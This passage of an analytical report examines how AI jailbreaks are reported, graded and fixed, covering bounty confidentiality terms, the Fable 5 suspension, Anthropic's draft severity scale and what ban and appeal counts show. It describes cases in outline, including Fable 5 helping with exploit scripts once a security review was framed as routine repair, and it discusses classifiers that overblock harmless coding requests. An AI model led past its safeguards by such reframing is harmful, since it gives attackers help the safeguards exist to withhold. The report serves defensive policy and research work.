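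Users who come across such images by accident also need guidance, because someone trying to help might otherwise attach the image to an ordinary report. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, included such guidance in its form. Google separately directs researchers to its process for reporting illegal content.

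### Confidentiality agreements

Researchers who join a bounty get permission to test but give up much of their freedom to discuss what they find. Participants in Anthropic's biology program may say that the program exists and that they take part, but they need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, the test questions or details of the safeguards. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement for its biology bounty covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

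The rules vary a good deal between programs, even at the same company.

| Program | Who can report | May the researcher publish? | May the researcher tell other vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security flaws | Anyone, except people under sanctions or living in sanctioned countries | Yes, after agreeing on timing | Yes |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing on timing | Yes |
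| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Only with consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Only with consent | Unclear |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly to agreements with no end date. Under coordinated disclosure, the older custom in software security, a researcher reported a flaw privately and gave the company a few months to fix it before publishing. During that time the researcher could still warn other affected companies. An open-ended agreement removes the deadline and may stop the researcher from warning other companies. It also keeps governments and the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies repair them.

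Such terms may also drive skilled people away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organization about its own faults. Users of the technology forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, and one who was interested in the work called the agreement "a lot to ask". These comments show that the terms put some people off, but they are too few to show how many researchers stay away.

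Anthropic's cyber program shows that a provider can accept serious reports without such an agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open there because of outside pressure, after a reported cyber jailbreak led to Fable 5's suspension. That probably played a part, but cyber and biological harms also differ. When someone publishes a way to find software flaws, defenders can use it to find and patch them. Society can't protect itself against a new pathogen as quickly, so stricter rules for biology are reasonable, though they don't need to be permanent.

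The proposal would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. After a fix or a set period, researchers could describe their work in general terms. They could also tell governments and any other company whose models had the same weakness. Anthropic's policy for ordinary security flaws already promises that the company "will never attempt to restrict" researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other services. Extending that promise to the biology bounty would remove much of the uncertainty.

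### Reports that get no answer

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gave for such reports. His screenshots included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product reporting, the thumbs-down button let them label a single response as unsafe but gave them nowhere to explain the technique behind it. They received no acknowledgment. This may be adequate for a user reporting one offensive answer, but not for someone who can elicit hundreds of dangerous ones.

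Personal contacts help only to a limited extent. Gleave's organization tests models for several developers before release, and he has contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper say that companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables and don't promise to act.

They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, because an injured person could later use a company's record of a risk to show negligence. That incentive is real, but silence would be a poor response to it, since the researcher still has a copy of the email and a company that ignored a clear warning might look worse in court than one that investigated it. Understaffing explains an automated reply at least as well as fear of lawsuits does.

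Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that researchers outside the bounties have no safe way to report chemical or biological jailbreaks to developers. This is too strong for Anthropic, which has a public form and email address for jailbreak reports. But a researcher who doesn't know about or trust these channels may still post the finding on social media.

### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about existing reporting channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. They compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and groups that collect reports of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations.

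Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, which matters to anyone who has broken a usage policy. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations in some way. But the researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or pass them to competitors, even when their models might have the same flaw.

The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Reporters wanted short forms, while the people who handle reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Developers need to know the model and version, whether the person used a website, an app or the API, and sometimes their location. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. Only two asked whether the reporter had made the flaw public or was about to, although recipients said they needed this to decide what was urgent.

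Someone who reports the same flaw to several organizations has to fill in a separate form for each. The forms for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's Bugcrowd program and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates fixes for software flaws, have at least 30 required fields in total (5, 8, 4 and 13, respectively), many of which ask for the same information.

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool the researchers built, has up to 30 fields, six of them required. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the third answer is yes, the tool lists the authorities to contact and doesn't accept the report.

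FLARE-AI then produces a report that both people and software can read. The user can download it or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and incident databases. The tool suggests recipients based on the affected model. By default, it doesn't store reports or ask who the user is, so the user keeps control and the tool doesn't collect unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

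Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team then clarified confusing terms and added missing options. These trials tested whether people could use the form. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI could have sent Barton-Cooper's report to several companies at once, but xAI could still have left it unanswered.

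### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent clearinghouse that would follow each report until the flaw is fixed. It would verify reporters' identities, accept jailbreaks all year and have outside specialists check whether the resulting answers are dangerous. It would then notify every affected company and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix the problem. Afterward, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty and release overall figures.

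Under the proposal, researchers wouldn't have to guess which companies to contact, and no company would be the sole judge of its own failures. Companies could also share examples of attacks to train their classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to use the agreement more and disclose how much they use it.

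A clearinghouse would fund its bounties with money from the companies whose products it judged. A company could refuse to join, or stop paying if it disliked its grades. Companies that exclude jailbreak reports today are probably the least likely to join. Unless governments required participation, the clearinghouse might mainly improve reporting to companies that already take it seriously. Verifying researchers' identities would also deter those who want to remain anonymous.

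The proposal is modeled on CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, worked with the affected companies and published advisories. It normally publishes 45 days after the first report, even if no fix is available. This gives companies time to act but prevents them from suppressing a finding. FLARE-AI can already send reports into CERT/CC's process, so a clearinghouse for AI could build on an existing system.

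### The case for keeping jailbreaks secret

The strongest argument for lasting secrecy is that a jailbreak can remain useful to attackers long after its discovery. A provider may block the reported version but leave a close variation open, so publishing even a "fixed" jailbreak can help attackers find the next one. The technique may also work on other companies' models. UK AISI and FAR.AI both found that attacks can keep working after they become public.

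Jailbreaks can also be easier to use than many software exploits, because a beginner may only need to copy text that an expert spent days finding. If a jailbreak gives someone help with a biological weapon, even one successful user could do irreversible harm. Preventing that matters much more than a researcher's wish for public credit.

Confidentiality can also improve testing, because providers would share less sensitive information if every participant could publish it. A list of forbidden biology questions indicates which knowledge is dangerous, and details of a classifier help attackers as well as testers.

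These are good reasons to withhold working prompts and harmful answers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, but they don't justify keeping a jailbreak from other vendors. If it works on several companies' models, each company needs to know. They also don't justify forbidding a researcher to say, once the flaw is fixed, that it existed and what kind of harm it made possible.

Too much secrecy also has risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's own warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, someone with a jailbreak might sell it on the black market. Others might publish it out of frustration or to force a quick fix.

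The hardest decision is whether to publish a general description of a jailbreak technique. A skilled attacker might reconstruct the method from a short summary, while defenders might learn nothing from a vaguer one. A coordinator could decide case by case after checking whether the technique still works on the major models. A fixed deadline for publishing everything would be too risky for the most dangerous jailbreaks, but a fixed date for reviewing whether each one should stay secret would at least keep secrecy from continuing by default.

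### Where the comparison with software fails

Publishing a software flaw lets the people at risk protect themselves by installing a patch or by not using the program until one is available. With a jailbreak, the customer may be the attacker, and the potential victims may never have used the model. An advisory can put pressure on the provider and inform other defenders, but it gives those victims little they can act on.

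CERT/CC's deadline also depends on a credible threat to publish. A clearinghouse could hardly threaten to release a working jailbreak for biological weapons, since that could do more harm than the provider's delay. It could instead announce that the provider had left a serious flaw open, without explaining how to exploit it. This would put some pressure on the provider but would also tell attackers where to look.

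Jailbreaks of hosted models should be easier to handle in one respect, because the provider can update its safeguards for every customer at once, whereas people who run their own software may take months to install a patch. A clearinghouse could therefore set shorter deadlines for a first fix than is usual for software, but it would need to check afterward for variations of the jailbreak.

It is harder to find out which other AI models have a flaw than which other software products do. Software companies can check whether their products contain the faulty code, but someone has to try a jailbreak on another model to find out whether it works there. A clearinghouse would have to run the tests that usage policies now forbid, so it would need a safe harbor from every provider on its list, including those that currently reject jailbreak reports.

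## How is a reported jailbreak graded and fixed?

Whoever receives a jailbreak report has to judge how dangerous the jailbreak is before deciding how fast to act. In June 2026 AI companies and the US government had no agreed way to judge this, and all users lost access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of a dispute over a single report. Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale and an account of the fix.

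### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted version for trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the new safeguards that week, found a way past them and told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other labs' models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials by Friday morning, according to an Axios report summarized in The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

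Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unexplained "national security threat". Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m.

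The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to impose a license requirement on a particular company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

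The US government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model before. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not design these powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, describe the letter that ended the controls. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

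### How serious was it?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Other officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had not taken the matter seriously.

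This argument has some force, because Anthropic had warned that the underlying model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so a way around them deserved attention even before anyone knew how serious it was. But the order is poor evidence of how severe officials thought the jailbreak was. In his letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials may also have had other motives. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release,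 according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few simple, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the report's one exploit demonstration.

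Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic had privately shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer who runs the company Luta Security. She says in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused an outright request for a security review but cooperated when they presented the job as routine repair. They then did several steps by hand to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and doesn't call it a bypass.

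She and the government may have been describing the same output. A script that tests a fix often has to trigger the original flaw, so it can also show an attacker how to exploit the flaw.

Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They knew from their own work that other AI models could find software flaws, but Moussouris says her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. Members of the public also could not try the technique on Fable 5 while it was offline.

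Anthropic's comparison shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but not what Fable 5 would have found in harder code with the same technique. Fable 5's safeguards are supposed to stop it from finding flaws that other widely available models miss. A better test would run Fable 5 on code containing such flaws and count how many it found with and without the technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in the report.

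### A scale for severity

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level:

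- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score, 4, is for expert-level help that could have severe consequences. The score falls if only some of the outputs work and it takes an expert to pick them out.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
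- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets zero.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is graded CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum grade. The grader may assign a higher one if, for example, the output is exceptionally dangerous, the weakness has no quick fix, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another open one.

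*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A harmless example of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component widely used in Java programs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, so the grader would have gone on to score the other axes and reached a severe rating. The grader could then have raised the rating further, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons to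 do so.

If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output, the capability gain is zero, because attackers can already detect Log4Shell with any scanner. The grader stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere does little good. But it also means a jailbreak's score can fall to zero without anyone fixing it. If five companies' models share a weakness, each company could cite the other four and score the jailbreak zero. A rival scale, in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, rates a technique as more severe if it affects more models and vendors. Anthropic's partners could close this loophole by comparing a jailbroken model only with help that attackers can get without jailbreaking another model.

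By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score zero for capability gain and be graded CJS-0, even though it was easy to use. Sacks said it opened the way to a cyberweapon, which would put it near the top of the capability-gain axis. Applying the scale would have shown both sides that they disagreed about capability gain, and that an experiment measuring it could settle the argument.

### How CNAS would grade it

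CNAS's proposal, published four days before the controls ended, also has four axes, and three of them roughly match Anthropic's.

| What the grader wants to know | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How much dangerous help does it add? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can others get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
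| How much work is left for the attacker? | Ease of weaponization | None |
| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | None | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition in CNAS's scheme because it lets a grader record directly that UK AISI's first jailbreak of Fable 5 worked only on single questions. With Anthropic's scheme, the grader would have to reflect that limit in the scores for capability gain or ease of weaponization, where a reader might not notice it.

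CNAS's axes also apply to any subject, whereas Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks. CNAS doesn't combine its axes into a single score, which makes jailbreaks harder to rank. But adding scores can give the same total to a narrow technique that provides expert help and a broad one that provides modest help, even though they need different responses.

### Developers grading themselves

CNAS and Anthropic differ most over who should grade reports. CNAS wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA to run a standing process that collects reports, reproduces the attacks, tests them on models from across the industry and judges their severity. Anthropic wants a shared standard that developers can apply to reports as they arrive.

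Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) objects that a scale will lack credibility if the companies it is used to judge maintain it, as it would if software vendors maintained their own ratings. Some software vendors do maintain their own. The author would prefer an existing industry body to run the scale, and suggests the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project he helped found.

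The objection is strongest for capability gain, because that axis takes the most judgment and a zero there ends the scoring. The rule against lowering a total therefore doesn't stop a developer from scoring itself too generously at the start. A developer could make a weaker model look equal by giving it more attempts or by choosing only easy flaws for the comparison. Anthropic had a lot to gain from a low rating in June, when its best models were offline and it was preparing a stock-market listing.

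But the objection is much weaker if others can repeat the comparison. Anthropic named all eight models, and Amazon's test code contained only known flaws and invented ones, so publishing it would probably put nobody at risk. If Amazon and Anthropic released that code with the number of attempts each model had, outsiders could check the most important score.

Giving the decision to a government wouldn't remove the conflict of interest either. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat", might have inflamed the dispute. A jailbreak's severity grade shouldn't depend on a reviewer's politics. It would probably work best for the developer to assign a quick provisional grade and for technical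 staff at a body such as CAISI to repeat the tests behind it.

Even an honest grade doesn't show how much harm a jailbreak could do in a particular system. Resilient Cyber compares the CJS scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. The US government recently stopped basing its agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS scores, which don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. Similarly, a jailbreak that may be a nuisance on a customer-service chatbot could be a disaster on an agent that controls a company's live systems.

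### The repair

To fix a jailbreak, staff first have to reproduce it. They need to know the model version, the safeguards in place and the attacker's settings. They also have to run the attack many times, since it may work only occasionally. Anthropic spent part of the two weeks after the order going over the evidence with Amazon and the government.

The next step is to look for variants, such as the same idea reworded, translated or spread over more turns. A classifier learns its boundary from examples, so if engineers train it only on the reported wording, it may recognize little else. CNAS points out that better data can sharpen the boundary but that no model generalizes perfectly, so some attacks will always remain.

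Engineers typically retrain the classifier by adding the attack and its variants as examples to block, and similar but harmless requests as examples to allow. Anthropic trained an improved classifier to target the behavior in Amazon's report. The harmless examples were probably the hard part, since programmers routinely ask for bug fixes. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

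That fallback is a little odd because, according to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If it answers the request, the attacker has lost almost nothing. The fix makes sense as a way to restore the boundary around Anthropic's most capable model, but it may have done little to stop anyone from getting this particular help.

A retest should cover the original attack, its variants, older jailbreaks and a large sample of ordinary requests, all on the exact configuration that customers will get. The configuration matters, as OpenAI found when a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

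After fixing a jailbreak, the provider has to watch for its return. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. When staff learn of a new technique, they can search these records for earlier uses of it, although some customers dislike the loss of privacy. Retraining can also make an old jailbreak work again, so a provider should test each new version against every jailbreak it has fixed.

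Anthropic plans to put temporary measures in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, before a full fix is ready. It is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, including those for its unpaid cyber program.

### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique described in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. It also says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

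The figure covers only this jailbreak, and Anthropic doesn't say how many variants of it were tried. A classifier could stop 99% of attempts that follow the report closely but far fewer that change the approach. Changed attempts are the more realistic threat, because attackers adapt when a technique stops working.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many cases it tested. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300 attempts with no failures to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. The figure doesn't show whether retrying would eventually work or whether the failures all come from a few unusual pieces of code.

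No outside body has publicly confirmed the number either. Resilient Cyber says CAISI independently verified it, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the safeguards and found them very strong.

Moussouris had predicted that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. She was right about the weakening, since Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. She may also have been right that no real fix was possible, depending on whether variants of the jailbreak still work. In the same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof rules out a perfect fix, but a fix can still make the next jailbreak much harder to find.

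### The cost to everyone else

Attacks are rare among ordinary coding requests, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are attacks, and that a classifier blocks 99% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so only about one blocked request in 100 is an attack. If engineers make the classifier stricter to catch the last attack and the false-positive rate rises to 2%, it blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests.

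Anthropic hasn't published how much the June repair increased false positives, but tests of the launch version give some idea of how much a wide safety margin can lower performance. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 56% when refusals counted as wrong answers, which moved it from second place to 94th. On a separate test of agents, it completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so diversion may not explain the whole gap.

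The filters also affect researchers who study jailbreaks. While preparing the Resilient Cyber article, its author asked Fable 5 for recent jailbreak research, and a classifier switched him to the older model.

Some of this overblocking is temporary. In early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked requests fell by 55%, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards no weaker than the old ones, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. But the total doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones, so the drop alone can't confirm that nothing dangerous now gets through.

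### Withholding a release

CNAS suggests matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak. A provider or government can patch it, rework the safeguards, limit access to people with a verified identity or cut off the public altogether. It can also protect likely targets, for instance by helping to secure their systems. In June the US government went almost directly to the most drastic of these options. Anthropic might have offered a middle course by diverting every cybersecurity request to an older model, as it was already doing for nearly all biology requests, though officials might not have accepted it.

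A provider can avoid an emergency recall by not releasing the model. On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He also said that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the training delay. Only the release pause deals directly with jailbreaks, because it affects who can use a model that already exists, while the training delay affects when the next one will exist.

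A pause before release is much less disruptive than June's suspension because nobody has built a business on the model yet. It also keeps attackers from using the model before it is fixed, and gives testers time, which UK AISI lacked when it examined Fable 5. The delay mainly hurts people who would have used the model for good purposes, including defenders looking for flaws in their own systems. The signatories of June's open letter thought that keeping the model from such users was itself dangerous. Anthropic could reduce this harm by giving vetted defenders early access, as it did with Mythos.

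Anthropic decides when its filters have improved enough to end the pause, but it also wants the revenue from the new model. Outsiders could hold it to the pause more easily if it said beforehand how long the filters must withstand expert attackers, what access those attackers will have, and how many harmless requests the filters may block. A pause protects people only from what the withheld model can do that available models can't. Once a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers can use that one, and defenders who were waiting for Anthropic's model may be worse off.

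## What do counts of bans and reports show?

A provider can find out how well its filters work by attacking them, but that doesn't show how much abuse takes place. To judge that, outsiders mostly rely on enforcement counts, published totals of actions such as banning accounts or reporting users to the authorities. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. Abuse of Claude may have grown that fast, but Anthropic may also have detected more of it or started banning people for other reasons.

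### From an attempt to a published number

A published total includes abuse only if the provider detects it and responds by banning the account or filing a report, rather than just blocking the request or sending a warning. The total also depends on the rule the provider uses to count these actions, and it includes harmless users whom the provider banned or reported by mistake.

A published count of bans can rise because more accounts abuse the service, because the provider detects more of them, or because it bans a larger share of those it detects. Suppose 100,000 accounts abuse a service over six months. The provider detects 20% of them and bans half of those, so it reports 10,000 bans. In the next six months the number of abusive accounts falls to 50,000, but a new classifier raises the detection rate to 80%. The provider still bans half of the accounts it detects, so the published count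 doubles to 20,000 even though the number of abusive accounts has halved.

The size of a count also depends on the unit. Amazon says its photo-storage service reported 21,437 images of suspected child abuse in 2025, which came from 3,069 accounts, so counting images gives a figure about seven times as large as counting accounts.

Prevalence is the estimated share of all use that is abusive, including abuse the provider didn't detect. An enforcement count doesn't measure prevalence, because it omits undetected abuse and isn't divided by total use.

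### Anthropic's bans

Anthropic has published the same three figures for four half-years. The last two columns of the table follow from them.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
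| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Bans fell by more than a third in the first half of 2025 and later jumped, but these changes alone are not enough to conclude that abuse fell or rose by similar amounts.

Business growth probably explains a good part of the jump in bans. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of active accounts alongside its bans, but revenue gives a rough idea of growth. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If revenue in the last quarter of 2025 fell between the figures for the quarters on either side, it grew between 2.7 and 5.9 times from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while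 bans grew 7.9 times. Revenue is a poor stand-in for accounts, since one large business can spend more than a million casual users do, so this comparison can't show how much of the increase in bans remains unexplained.

Anthropic may also be banning people for more reasons. Its figures for early 2025 mentioned only violations of its usage policy, the rules on harmful use. The next report added violations of its terms of service and its supported-regions policy. Anthropic may have changed what it counted or just described it more fully. But the new wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, so it can't by itself explain the rise that followed, though stricter enforcement of those rules could.

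Many of the bans people complain about have no obvious connection with harmful use. *Claude封号简史* ("A Short History of Claude Bans", 袁 2026) describes identity checks, reviews of who owns corporate customers, and systems to stop rivals from copying the model. Claude isn't officially available in mainland China, so users there buy accounts or go through resellers. One user expected to be banned for being in China, but was banned because Anthropic's system classified him as under 18. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. Those complaints date from October, after the period of the 11.4 million bans, and the reasons given for the bans are the users' own. But they show how a ban can result from someone's nationality or location without any dangerous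 request.

Some people may also be banned many times. Someone who opens ten accounts and loses each of them adds ten to the total. 袁 mentions a user whose new account lasted one minute, and a ban like that counts as much as one against an account that did serious damage. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. If all those accounts were banned in the first half of the year, they would make up only 0.2% of the bans in that period.

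Anthropic could separate these explanations with figures it presumably has or could estimate.

| Possible reason for the rise | Figure that would help test it |
|---|---|
| Claude has more users | Active accounts and new accounts |
| A larger share of users are abusive | Prevalence in a random sample |
| Anthropic detects more abuse | Detection rate on a fixed set of test cases |
| It bans for more reasons | Bans by cause |
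| It bans where it once warned | Warnings and suspensions alongside bans |
| Banned users keep returning | Estimated number of separate operators |
| It carried out a one-time sweep | Monthly totals |

Counts of bans by cause would be the most useful. The figures would be alarming if most of the bans were for fraud or malware, but a poor measure of dangerous use if 10 million of them were for location, age or resale.

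Anthropic's stock-market filing gives one figure that has a denominator. The company estimates that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. According to the filing, as quoted in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026), Anthropic records this revenue "before restricting or terminating their access". Evidently, some of the customers it acts against are paying customers rather than throwaway free accounts. But the percentage doesn't measure the prevalence of abuse, because it covers only customers Anthropic identified, mixes harmful use with breaches of commercial terms, and probably includes what those customers paid for ordinary work.

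### What successful appeals measure

A successful appeal usually means Anthropic has accepted that a ban was wrong. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in early 2026, and so did the number of successful appeals per ban. The increase in bans alone therefore doesn't explain the rise in successful appeals.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic made mistakes more often as it banned more people. But it could also have become more generous to people who appealed, or worked through a backlog from earlier months. A rise in age-related bans could also raise the success rate of appeals, even if Anthropic's other decisions were as accurate as before. An adult whom the system takes for a child can prove their age with an identity document, while someone banned for suspicious requests may have no way to prove good intentions.

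The error rate across all bans is much harder to estimate, because only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, the 42,000 reversals amount to an error rate of 0.37%. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the rate is 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably between the two, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Some still do, and 袁 describes a template for appeal letters that has circulated on a Chinese forum since August 2024, with advice on explaining away suspicious logins. Anthropic may have wrongly granted some appeals and wrongly refused others.

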